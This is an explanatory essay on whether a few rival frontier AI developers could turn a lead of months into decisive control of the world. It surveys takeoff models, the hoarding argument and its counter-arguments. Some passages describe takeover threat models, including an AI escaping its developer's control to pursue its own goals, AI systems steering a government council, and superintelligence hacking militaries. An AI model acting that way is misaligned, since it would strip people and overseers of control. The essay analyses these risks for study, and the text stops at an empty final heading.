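# Concentration of frontier AI among a few rival developers, and the lead that could decide control

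## From few developers to control of the world: the claim and its parts

Frontier AI is concentrated when only a handful of organisations build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. These *frontier developers* are companies or laboratories that train AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached at the time. They need *compute*, the computing capacity used to develop, train and run their models, and its cost may rise until only two or three rivals can afford it. In most industries that would be a problem for competition law, but some researchers think the stakes in AI are much higher, because a developer that is a few months ahead could gain decisive power over the world, for itself or for the government behind it.

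The claim is that the number of frontier developers will fall to two or three, that one of them will get ahead of the others, and that its lead will then become power that nobody else can check. A person can accept one of these steps and still reject the next.

At the start of December 2026, four American companies are at or close to the frontier: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Which one leads depends on the measure. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second on an index that combines many tests. On the Arena site, where users vote between models without knowing which is which, Google held the top places and Meta came fourth in the last full week of November, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first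 in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, which uses their own test of fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance.

### What it means to be ahead

One developer can lead another in time or in capability. A *time lead* is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. A *capability lead* is how much more the leader's systems can do than the follower's at the same moment. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports both kinds of lead for American developers over Chinese ones. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 18 points less than Claude Fable 5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index, which is a capability lead. The article also says Chinese models are falling up to nine months behind, which is a time lead.

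The pace of progress connects a lead in time to a lead in capability. Let C(t) be the leader's capability at time t, on any scale, and suppose that the follower travels the same path L months later. The capability lead is then C(t) − C(t − L), or roughly L multiplied by the monthly rate of progress. If L stays fixed, faster progress widens the capability lead.

Exponential growth makes the effect much stronger. Suppose, for illustration, that the longest project an AI system can finish alone doubles in length every six months. A follower six months behind can then handle projects half as long as the leader's. If the doubling time falls to one month and stays there for half a year, the follower is still six months behind but can handle projects only one sixty-fourth as long. This assumes that the lag, L, stays constant, and a large part of the dispute is about whether it would. A follower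 might shorten L by copying, or L might grow because the leader has better tools or more chips.

This is why so much of the literature focuses on *takeoff speed*, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level to far above human-level ability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that a faster takeoff would leave a bigger gap between the first project and the next. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group guide to the chapter on this topic, adds that a large gap could come from an abrupt jump or from one project growing faster than the others for some time.

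The best-known route to a fast takeoff is an *intelligence explosion*, the rapid growth in AI capability that could follow once AI does most AI research, as better systems do better research and so produce still better systems. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, an analysis from a careers advice organisation, describes how the first developer to automate its research could pull ahead of everyone else. Competitors might start explosions of their own, but the leader's advantage could last if they began far enough behind or if its first boost were large enough. A fast takeoff that speeds up progress equally for everybody widens the capability lead but leaves the time lead unchanged, as in the example above. If an intelligence explosion makes the leader's research faster than the follower's, the time lead grows too.

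Outsiders may have trouble telling which developer leads. A developer can use a model internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. This is called *internal deployment*, and 80,000 Hours notes that companies already do it with some models. A ranking of public models can therefore fail to show a lead, or show one that no longer exists.

### What it would mean to win

Bostrom calls the end of the chain a *decisive strategic advantage*. He defined it, in Grace's wording, as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". Being the richest company in the world would not be enough, nor would having the best AI by a wide margin, unless that lead could overcome whatever everyone else could do in response.

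The power to destroy would not be enough for a decisive strategic advantage either. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that domination may require safety from existing and future attacks, which is much harder to get than the ability to threaten destruction. A state with nuclear weapons can do terrible harm to its enemies without being able to rule them. The same entry notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. So no fixed level of AI capability gives a developer a decisive strategic advantage, because the advantage depends on what others have, including their AI.

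Bostrom also distinguished having a decisive advantage from using it. Using it could create what he called a *singleton*, a single global decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major coordination problems. A group of people might have a decisive advantage but hold back from using it, because they disagree among themselves or dislike the risk. Bostrom thought a superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at nearly all mental work, would be more likely than a human group to use it.

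### How the chain can break

The number of frontier developers may not fall, and 80,000 Hours describes one way it could rise. A frontier model currently needs a very expensive first stage of training, called pre-training. If developers started getting more of their gains from inference scaling, which means giving a finished model more compute while it works on a task, the cost of entry might drop and the number of frontier companies might jump. The count can change quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reported that the number of developers above one threshold on its index rose from two to six in about six weeks.

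Having more developers would not by itself make the world safe from domination. One company out of twenty could still pull far ahead of the rest. Bostrom even took seriously the possibility that a quite small team could do so, if most of the necessary insights were already in open research and only had to be combined. The argument does not strictly require that there be few developers, though this probably strengthens it by leaving fewer rivals who might catch up.

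Two or three developers might also remain without any of them pulling far ahead. They might trade the lead with every release, as companies in other industries do for decades. An intelligence explosion might never come or, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges, might fizzle quickly and let the laggards catch up. Such a world could have high prices and heavy corporate lobbying, but no single developer would be in a position to take over.

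Finally, one developer might have a large and lasting lead without gaining anything close to control. Grace gives an extreme case in which all the running copies of one AI program are together worth more than everything the rest of humanity could do. The program's maker might still have no decisive strategic advantage, because the copies work for different parties with different aims. She calls this the usual outcome for new technology. Whether AI follows the same pattern depends partly on whether the leader sells its best systems or hoards them, and she thinks one option will probably be obviously better in the circumstances. For example, she says the lone inventor of writing should probably not have kept it to himself in the hope of seizing power, even though it might well have looked to him like a way to speed up his own improvement.

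The developer with the most capable AI could still fail to gain control in other ways. A government could take over the company. The company could seize one institution while the others carry on without it, because no institution today makes all the important decisions, not even the most powerful government in the world, as 80,000 Hours observes. Or the company could lose control of its own AI, in which case someone or something else may end up with unchecked power.

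A claim that depends on several steps is less likely than it seems when told as a story. Someone who gave each of the three steps here an even chance, assuming the earlier ones had happened, would give the whole claim a one in eight chance. That estimate covers only the scenario in which a few rivals remain and one of them then gains control of the world. It would be too low for the danger of domination in general, because a runaway developer could also emerge from a crowded field.

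### Companies, countries and who gives the orders

People arguing about "the lead" often confuse one company's lead over another in the same country with one country's lead over another. A country's lead is the gap between its best developer and the best developer abroad, so it can be long even when the companies at home are level with each other. A policy can also affect one kind of lead without affecting the other. For example, Tom's Hardware reports that the US Department of Commerce tightened its rules on renting advanced computing capacity to Chinese firms. Such rules may lengthen America's lead over China, but they don't give Anthropic or OpenAI a lead over the other.

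Two rival companies in one country also answer to the same courts, and their government could regulate them, break them up or force them to share what they have. No comparable authority exists above the United States and China. A company that wanted to dominate the world would first have to overcome its own government, unless that government was cooperating with it.

It also matters who controls the developer. A government that decides what a company builds and who may use it has in effect acquired the company's lead, whereas one that only sets safety rules leaves the company in charge of its models. According to Grace's summary of Bostrom, large powers would want to monitor AI projects, or take them over, if they saw an intelligence explosion coming. The summary also distinguishes the number of people who work on a project, which may be thousands, from the number who control it, which may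 be five.

A government can also have formal control of AI while companies hold the real control. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with an invented company, Apex AI, whose systems learn to do AI research as well as human scientists in 2029. Rivals, some of them in China, are only months behind. The US government responds by putting all American AI development under a secret council of officials and executives. This gives the state formal control, but Apex has three of the nine seats and also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2035 the executives of Apex and its main American competitor could seize the council, but they don't need to because their systems already steer its decisions. 80,000 Hours calls the story very stylised, but it shows why "the government would step in" is an incomplete answer to the worry about companies.

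### The rival views

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert beliefs about advanced AI into three groups. Under the *dominance doctrine*, the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power over all others. In this view, AI takes over most or all of the work of AI research, after which any gap between developers can only grow. The leader's AI then produces new weapons and defences, possibly including cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation and missile defences that undo nuclear deterrence. The leader can use these to force every other AI programme to stop, by threat or by attack, and make its position permanent.

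People who hold the *extinction doctrine* agree with most of the dominance doctrine's claims about the pace and power of AI, but they expect that the builders of a superintelligence would be unable to control it. They think the likely result is human extinction or permanent disempowerment, whoever finishes first. Under the *replacement doctrine*, AI does some or most of the tasks that people do now, faster and more cheaply, but it does not give anyone a military technology that defeats all others. People who hold this view range from optimists to those who fear mass manipulation and extreme concentrations of wealth. Amadori and colleagues concede that the boundaries between the doctrines are blurred and that many experts hedge. They also note that the dominance doctrine leaves open whether a state that won the race could remain internally stable.

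The three doctrines do not depend on how many developers there are, so they do not quite match the positions in the dispute about concentration. One view is that a lead of months could decide who controls the world, because AI would do years of research in that time. The opposing view is that leads shrink and power stays divided, because technology usually spreads and, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote in a contribution to Grace's guide, a small group with better technology will normally still do research more slowly than the rest of the world.

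People also disagree about policy. Some would protect the lead of one responsible developer or one group of countries. Others would keep the rivals evenly matched so that each can check the rest. Still others would stop the race because they think no winner could be trusted with the power it gained, or could keep it.

What divides them comes down to a handful of questions:

- Does the manufacture of advanced chips limit how many frontier developers there can be?
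- Will the cost of frontier AI leave only two or three companies able to pay for it?
- How long do leads last, and how much of a lead can a developer hide?
- When AI does the research, does the leader pull further away, or do the followers speed up as well?
- What would a developer need besides better AI to turn its lead into control, and who could stop it?
- Does a race among a few rivals make each of them less careful about safety?

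## The view that a lead of months could decide control

People who hold this view start from the observation that rivals in a technology race are seldom level. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both treated as strategically important, and estimated how far the second country to develop each one was behind the first.

| Technology | Gap in months |
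|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | 36 |
| Launching a satellite | 4 |
| Launching a human into space | 1 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 60 |

Bostrom concluded that the leader in a technology race is typically a few months to a few years ahead. His evidence was a small sample of six races between the same two governments, all of which needed heavy engineering. He thought discoveries in mathematics might be a closer match for AI, because they need no new factories. In one such case, British government cryptographers had two of the central ideas of modern encryption by the early 1970s, and academics did not find them until 1976 and 1978.

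Technological leads used to last much longer. China kept silk-making to itself for over two thousand years, and Bostrom accepted that technology now spreads far faster. But he didn't think leads could disappear entirely unless the rivals coordinated. Some projects have better staff or better luck, and a rival that has backed the wrong approach may need many months to switch, even if it can watch the leader.

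### How the usual gap compares with a takeoff

A fast takeoff is over in hours, days or weeks. A rival one month behind, the smallest gap in the table, would probably not have started its own takeoff when the leader finished. A moderate takeoff takes months or years and a slow one takes decades or centuries, according to *Superintelligence 6*, an earlier part of Grace's reading guide. Several projects would go through a slow takeoff at the same time, and Bostrom didn't expect any of them to get far enough ahead to dominate. He thought a moderate takeoff could easily end with or without one dominant project.

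Two projects' takeoffs can also overlap and still leave one project far ahead. In Bostrom's example, each takeoff lasts one year and the leader starts six months before the follower. The AI takes nine months to reach what he calls the *crossover*, where it contributes more to its own improvement than its makers and the rest of the world do. It then takes three more months to reach strong superintelligence, which in his scheme exceeds the combined ability of all humanity. The leader gets there in month 12, when the follower is halfway through its own takeoff and still three months from the crossover. Bostrom thought this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, which it could make permanent by disabling the competing projects.

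The last stretch is so quick in this example because the AI helps to improve itself, and it gets better at this as it improves. Bostrom sets the rate of improvement equal to the effort put into improving the AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. Let I be the AI's capability and c the constant effort that people put in, and suppose that the difficulty falls as 1/I. With people's effort alone, dI/dt = cI, so capability grows exponentially, and Bostrom chooses c so that it doubles every 18 months. At the crossover, where I = c, he adds the AI's own effort, and the equation becomes dI/dt = (c + I)I. The next doubling then takes 7.5 months instead of 18, and capability tends to infinity as the time since the crossover approaches 18 months.

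At the crossover, the leader is about 1.1 times as capable as a follower three months behind on the same curve. The ratio is 1.6 a year after the crossover and more than 4 17 months after it, although the follower is still three months behind. Bostrom meant the model only as an illustration. Real growth would slow near physical limits, if not sooner, and he said that nobody had yet established how the difficulty changes around human level.

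Grace notes that before the crossover, most of the project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast as the project. The leader's private advantage therefore starts late, which helps the followers.

Followers can also copy the leader. Bostrom compared the leader to a racing cyclist who shields the riders behind from the wind, but pointed out that a rider who drops too far back loses that shelter. A follower might fall so far behind that it can't understand or use the leader's discoveries. The leader might also get better at stopping leaks, or sabotage its competitors. And if AI does most of the work, the leader has fewer employees for rivals to bribe or hire away.

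### One winner without a fast takeoff

Many people who doubt Bostrom's conclusion expect something more like the Industrial Revolution, with continuous progress in many places and frequent trade and theft of technology between them. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, argued that one project could win even then. He took Christiano's slogan that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster, and asked what would follow if it were true.

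Kokotajlo argues that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have taken over the entire world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, when navies had iron-hulled steamships. By "obsolete" he means something like one new ship being able to defeat all the old ones together. A fighter plane could shoot down planes 30 years older until it ran out of ammunition. Kokotajlo says that he is no historian but feels fairly confident about this.

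No state got 30 years ahead of all the others. But if progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about four months to three years would put a project equally far ahead, and leads of about that length are common in technology today.

Kokotajlo uses a toy model to answer the usual objection that a single project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. In the model, each project decides whether to publish or hoard its discoveries, and can use all the public discoveries plus its own private ones. The best-equipped project is therefore the one with the largest private hoard, even if it makes only a small part of the world's discoveries.

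Suppose, for example, that the rest of the world publishes 100 ideas a year, while the leader finds and hides 10 and its nearest rival finds and hides 8. After three years the leader can use 330 ideas and the rival 324. The leader is ahead of everyone even though it found fewer than one in ten of the new ideas, and its lead over the rival grows by two ideas a year. If having more ideas also helps a project find new ones faster, the lead grows faster too.

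Kokotajlo also thought that a leader could keep its secrets for long enough. Leaking and spying depend on people and institutions, which he didn't expect to speed up as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still tested its first bomb four years after the United States. England, as he remembered it, tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but secrets leak more easily from a whole economy than from one AI project. The leader also wouldn't have to sell its discoveries to survive, since investors, a parent company or a government could support it for years.

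The other projects could form a coalition and share everything with each other but nothing with the leader. Kokotajlo thought AI researchers would find this harder than countries find a trade embargo, because so much of their progress comes from a few talented people talking face to face. A coalition that did succeed would in effect be another project, and it might gain the decisive advantage itself.

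Kokotajlo then imagined a scenario in which the leading companies "go quiet", hoarding their own work while still using everybody else's. The leader starts a year ahead, but leaks and sales cut the lead to six months. He says six months would by then be equivalent to 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. His own multiplier of 10 to 100 gives only 5 to 50 years, and 5 years is far short of the 30 years his historical argument requires. Even with the higher range, he called a takeover "perhaps still not probable". He estimated that, if Christiano's slogan is right, there was a chance of 30% or more that some project or AI would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

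### The mistake in the hoarding argument

In January 2021 Kokotajlo withdrew a central part of this argument. He wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) that "My original argument was wrong." He had confused a lead in hoarded ideas with a lead in time.

The example with 330 and 324 ideas has the same flaw. The leader is six ideas ahead, but the rival gains 108 ideas a year and will reach 330 in about three weeks. Faster public progress shortens the lead further. A lead of 100 secret ideas lasts a year when everybody else gains 100 ideas a year, but only about five weeks when they gain 1,000.

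Kokotajlo compared two projects that keep all their ideas to themselves to identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway. If one enters the ramp three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leading project's new ideas instead come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars and supplying most of their acceleration. The distance between them then grows a little, but the gap in seconds becomes much smaller.

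He still stood by his claims that faster progress shortens the lead a project needs and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are reasonably common. But he no longer believed that a project could easily keep such a lead while the whole world sped up around it. He thought a single corporation would probably still gain a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

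This correction matters a great deal for the more recent versions of the argument, because they depend on the speed-up coming mainly from inside the leading company, from AI that its competitors don't yet have.

### "Mere months"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, wrote about this in 2024 mostly as a contest between the United States and China. He expected a superintelligent workforce to develop a century's worth of military technology in less than a decade. He thought a lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. If the intelligence explosion is rapid, he found it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because in those months AI might go from roughly human level to substantially superhuman. He suggested that the first superintelligent systems might be able to shut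 down a military without such systems by hacking it, even before their owner had deployed them widely.

Aschenbrenner's claim is conditional, and he says nobody knows the limits of science or the many frictions that could slow things down. He also expected China to steal the key algorithms or the trained models unless American companies greatly improved their security. By his account, then, an American lead might not last long enough to matter.

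A year later, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about a race of this kind. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research because it wants to win arms races against both China and its American rivals. By the middle of 2027, according to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, most of OpenBrain's research is automated and runs at ten times the old speed.

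The scenario assumes a modest lead, and its dramatic results come from the acceleration. It describes the forecast as an "impossible task". A note added in November 2025 says that 2027 had been the authors' single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly what people can across the board), while their median dates were somewhat later. One of them, the blogger Scott Alexander, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, that the median outcome for a forecast like theirs is "being totally humiliated". The scenario shows what the authors think would follow if a lead of three to nine months existed at the critical time and research then went ten times faster. Given these doubts, it should not be read as evidence that either will happen.

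In June 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra applied the argument to today's leading companies in *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026). She wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of each other for about two years, with fairly interchangeable products. She thought this balance might not last, because the same lead in time becomes a much larger lead in capability once AI enormously speeds up AI research. She saw a good chance that a company a few months ahead around the time AI matches people at AI research would quickly build systems vastly more powerful than any competitor's.

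Cotra cares about the size of that gap because she expects people to need AI to defend themselves against AI. Software companies already use AI to find and repair weaknesses that other AI can exploit. If one company's systems are far better than everyone else's, no other systems can protect against them. The police and the military would then have to buy protection against that company from the company itself. The company might also keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons.

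### What a speed-up does to a three-month lead

Round numbers can be used to check Cotra's point. An *old-pace month* is the progress a developer makes in one month before automation. Suppose the leader automates its research and immediately goes 10 times faster. Its rival is three months behind and continues at the old pace until it reaches the same stage, when it also goes 10 times faster. The table gives each developer's position in old-pace months, with zero as the point where a developer automates its research.

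| Calendar months since the leader automated | Leader | Rival | Gap in old-pace months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| 1 | 10 | −2 | 12 |
| 2 | 20 | −1 | 21 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 6 | 60 | 30 | 30 |

Suppose the leader reaches automation three months before its rival, and automation makes progress ten times faster. When the rival reaches automation, the leader is already past it by as much progress as 30 months would have brought at the old pace. Both then move at the new speed, so that gap stays the same and the time lead remains three months. In general, a speed-up of s turns a time lead of L months into a gap of s × L months of progress at the old pace.

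Two and a half years of extra progress may be a large commercial advantage, but it is much less than the gaps in the military comparisons. Kokotajlo wanted 30 years, and Aschenbrenner drew on a war between armies whose technology was 20 to 30 years apart. To turn its lead into 25 years of progress, a developer three months ahead would need research to go 100 times faster, and one 12 months ahead would need it to go 25 times faster. At the tenfold speed in *AI 2027*, rivals three to nine months behind end up 2.5 to 7.5 years behind, measured at the old pace of research. The story goes on to a superhuman AI researcher, which would presumably increase the speed further.

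The speed-up also has to last. Suppose that research goes 100 times faster but runs out of easy gains after ten years' worth of progress at the old pace. The leader makes that progress in about five weeks and then slows down, so its lead never grows to much more than ten years' worth. The rival automates its research at the end of the third month, makes the same progress in another five weeks, and catches up early in the fifth month.

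Even if nothing runs out, the rival reaches each level of capability three months after the leader. If the leader's AI designs a new weapon in the first month, the rival's AI can design the same weapon in the fourth. To use a weapon nobody else has, the leader must build and use it within those three months, or at least do something in that time that stops the rival from following.

### What the argument needs

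The case for a decisive lead of months rests on several assumptions, and its own supporters express doubt about most of them.

1. AI makes research many times faster and keeps doing so for months. Cotra says that the dynamics depend heavily on takeoff speed, and Bostrom did not rule out a slow takeoff. Whether research really would accelerate this much is the largest technical question in the whole dispute.

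2. Most of the acceleration belongs to the leader. If it comes from public research, or from AI tools that everyone can buy, the time lead shrinks. This is what Kokotajlo overlooked in 2019. In a discussion under his 2021 review he agreed that leaks and spying would probably not speed up as much as the technology, which would help a leader, but he couldn't tell whether this was enough to make up for the shrinkage.

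3. One developer is months ahead at the moment when AI takes over the research, and the others can't close the gap by theft or imitation. Kokotajlo said in 2019 that he didn't feel particularly confident about leaks and wanted somebody to study them in depth. Aschenbrenner thought theft likely under the security of the time.

4. Progress in AI research turns into progress in weapons, defences or some other source of power. The arithmetic above counts old-pace months of AI research. A developer could be 25 years ahead in that and still have to build factories and test physical equipment at something closer to the normal speed. Aschenbrenner's remark about unknown frictions applies here, although he thought hacking might be enough by itself.

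5. A technological lead of 20 to 30 years is enough to defeat everyone else. Kokotajlo has kept to this claim, but he says he has only thought about it for a bit and not investigated it in detail. His examples are mostly of ships, planes and colonial conquest, and a country with nuclear weapons is a different kind of opponent.

6. Nobody stops the leader in time. Its own government might take it over, as Bostrom expected, and a rival country might do something more drastic. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander imagines that America is on course to reach superintelligence three months before China, and that China considers attacking American data centres. In the best case, he thinks, the same fear might lead to a deal.

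7. The leader wants to dominate and can direct its own AI. In 2019 Kokotajlo did not expect a human group to take over the world. A project that had succeeded in giving its AI the right goals might hold back, he thought, and perhaps help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects. He was more worried that the AI in the leading project would have goals of its own and take over itself.

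## The view that leads shrink and power stays divided

Many people who reject the idea of a decisive lead agree that AI may become extremely powerful. They doubt that one developer would have it alone for long enough to matter, or could turn it into physical power before anybody reacted. They argue that capability grows in small steps, that investors would notice such a large opportunity, that technology spreads, and that the physical world changes slowly. Most of these arguments imply only that a winner would need a longer lead, but the strongest version of the argument about the physical world rules out a winner.

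### Rivals would have something nearly as good

The argument from continuity goes back to a debate that the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, began in 2008. According to his summary in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability", taking weeks or hours, that would produce an AI far smarter than anything else around. Hanson disputed this. In the published debate (Hanson and Yudkowsky), he imagines a company called UberTool, which improves its own tools in private for as long as it can before selling anything. He compares it with the laboratory of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, which built tools to help it build better tools but never outgrew the rest of the industry.

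Christiano took up Hanson's position in a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% now, so even this "slow" takeoff would be very fast by historical standards. He thought AI that could produce 50% annual growth would probably arrive years before AI that could produce 100%. He still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

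Christiano's reason was that a slightly worse version of a powerful machine is easier to build and nearly as useful. If a developer can raise some sum, X, to train an AI that could take over the world, he argued, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half of X to train an AI that could transform the world, because the profits to be made in those six months would be enormous. By the time anyone built a system that could have dominated the world of 2018, the world would therefore be very different, and other people would already have systems almost as good.

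In *Against racing to AGI* (artificial general intelligence), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) apply this to decisive strategic advantage. They number levels of AI capability from 1 upward and point out that there may be no level at which a developer can dominate a rival just one level below. A developer at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not those at level 29. The lead time this requires depends on the speed of progress. If every developer climbs one level a month, the leader must be 15 months ahead. If they climb ten levels a month, about six weeks is enough.

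Yudkowsky went through the 2018 essay almost line by line in a published discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He accepts that every invention has slightly worse predecessors, but denies that those predecessors have only slightly smaller effects. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, their first powered aeroplane, but the prototypes were not just slower versions of it. Chimpanzees, he says, have at least 95% of the human brain's technology but far less than 10% of the human effect on the world.

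He also compares self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces 0.999 more on average, a single neutron leads to about 1,000 in total before the reaction dies out. If the average is 1.001, the reaction doubles about every 700 generations until something stops it. If self-improving AI has a similar threshold, a rival one month behind might still be below it and have a system that is of little use in a contest.

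Christiano had already conceded that nuclear weapons were the biggest exception to his rule and that the chimpanzees were the best argument against him. He replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers make their AI as useful as they can at every stage. Other exceptions are hard to find. *foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement*, which takes Yudkowsky's side, lists wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat, but concedes that such breakthroughs are rare where extreme profits are at stake. The rule is probably a fairly good one if its critics have to rely on such minor examples, though an AI that improves itself is a more plausible exception.

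The argument has a larger gap when people use it against a decisive lead. Continuity implies that somebody had a slightly weaker system slightly earlier, but that may have been the leader itself. A developer that improves smoothly and very fast, with its nearest rival three months behind, fits Christiano's premise and could still end up years ahead in capability. So continuity makes it unlikely that a small team will suddenly jump from far behind into the lead. To show that power stays divided, Christiano also needs a reason why several developers would be at about the same stage.

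### If size mattered that much, investors would have noticed

Leads may stay small for economic reasons. In 2019 Kokotajlo suggested to Christiano that, if progress depended mostly on compute, the project with the most compute would pull ahead. Christiano replied that compute would then be among the most valuable things in the world, and people would already be spending a large share of the world's income on it. A project with more compute than all others combined would be on the scale of a coalition of states. If a much smaller project could win just by being bigger than each of its rivals, investors must have missed a huge opportunity. He thought such a market failure was possible, but he wanted to know why it would happen.

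He had the same objection to hoarding technology. A company that sells access to its technology can spend the revenue on developing more, so a leader that refuses to sell will have less to spend than an ordinary competitor. If the leader's technology does make it far more productive than everyone else, it could grow to dominate the economy by selling products, without a secret project. RAND, an American research organisation, uses the term *decisive economic advantage* for an early lead that reinforces itself and becomes lasting dominance.

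Another critic thought Kokotajlo's story left out most of the growth a project would need to take over. A project that spends a billion dollars a year is about one hundred-thousandth the size of the world economy, so it would have to double about 17 times to match it. If the story begins when the project is only three doublings short of taking over, it doesn't explain how the project got that far.

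Kokotajlo answered that income is a bad measure of the ability to conquer. He roughly estimated that Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with less than a hundred-thousandth of the region's income, yet Cortés ruled it three years later. But many thousands of local allies and a smallpox epidemic also helped Cortés, so his success is weak evidence about what a technological lead can do alone.

Kokotajlo pointed out that DeepMind, which belonged to Google's parent company, had lost about a billion dollars a year and kept operating. But he later realized that patient investors are less help in a boom. If other people's AI products are making the economy grow very fast, an investor who can afford the leading project this year may be relatively poor in three years.

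Two ways around this came up in the discussion. A company can sell access to its AI while keeping the method secret, as Google does with its search engine. Or a government can tax the booming economy and fund a secret project with the revenue, so the project's budget grows with the boom.

The market-failure reply is therefore a strong argument against a small project taking over by surprise. It is a much weaker argument against control by two or three enormous developers, because Christiano's reasoning roughly predicts that outcome if scale matters a great deal. He also agreed that a major power could pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. He disputed that a mere project could do the same.

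### Rivals wear the lead away

Even a developer with a huge budget gets only a short lead if its rivals soon learn what it has discovered. In the law article *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues against the belief that a country can make itself secure by dropping its AI safety rules and racing ahead. The belief relies partly on what he calls the *durable lead assumption*, that a temporary burst of speed produces a lasting advantage. Abiri thinks this assumption is false because AI is software with both civilian and military uses, and software spreads quickly. He says the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months.

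That figure is weak evidence. It measures a lead in capability, and a small gap in test scores may take a short or long time to close. The trend has also not lasted, if Tom's Hardware is right that Chinese models are now falling up to nine months behind.

Abiri's conclusion also depends on how much a lead of a few months matters. He says it makes no sense to sacrifice safety permanently for an advantage that disappears within months. Aschenbrenner could accept that leads are this short and still disagree, because he thinks a few months might be decisive once AI does the research. Abiri's critique is strong as long as AI progresses at roughly its present speed. To apply it to an intelligence explosion, he would have to show that followers would also copy faster.

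Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give some reasons to think followers can keep up. Adding compute and data may bring smaller and smaller gains, which would make advancing the frontier harder than catching up. A follower can also train its model on the leader's outputs, and governments can steal models. AI companies are generally thought to be at security level two or three out of five, where level five would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it very unlikely that a few months of quick fixes could get these companies to level four or five.

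Anyone who steals a rival's technology still has to learn how to use it. One reader of Kokotajlo's essay noted that engineers in the Industrial Revolution could take 30 years to master a stolen design, whereas a rival in a much faster race might have only four months. Another reader thought the learning would probably speed up along with everything else. AI could help test and adjust stolen code, but engineers may still need time to develop a feel for how it works.

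Another reader returned to Kokotajlo's warship example. As he remembered the battleship era, a better design gave a country no great advantage, because every country with the necessary industry switched to it and the arms race started again. He thought a lasting gap in AI was more likely to come from infrastructure, and that a few leaked algorithms could not close it. If so, the spread of ideas makes a winner less likely but still possible. The leader would have to use its advantage before its secrets got out, or own something its rivals couldn't copy, such as a much larger supply of chips.

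### Adoption matters more than invention

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies a slower kind of diffusion, from the laboratory into the rest of the economy. His theory is about *general-purpose technologies* such as steam power, electricity and computers, which nearly every industry can use. He argues that they shift power towards the country that adopts them most widely, which may not be the one that invented them. In the late 19th century, for example, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States rose further by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries.

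Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2023 paper by Ding and Allan Dafoe for the view that countries are unlikely to turn advances in AI quickly into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, so a new design is of little use to a country without the factories to make it. Because robotics is progressing comparatively slowly, AI might not speed up weapons production enough, at least in the short term.

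The theory assumes that countries will have to absorb AI much as they absorbed electricity, by training workers and reorganising firms. Someone who believes in a decisive lead can reply that a sufficiently capable AI could do much of that work itself. No earlier general-purpose technology could, so we can't judge from history how much difference this would make. Until AI is that capable, Ding's argument favours a country that uses good AI everywhere over one whose best AI stays in the laboratory. It also gives a leader less reason to hoard its technology, because it would give up much of the benefit of adoption.

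Abiri's and Ding's arguments reinforce each other. If rivals can learn an advance within months but industry needs years to apply it, the leader loses much of its head start before its own industry benefits.

### The physical world is slow

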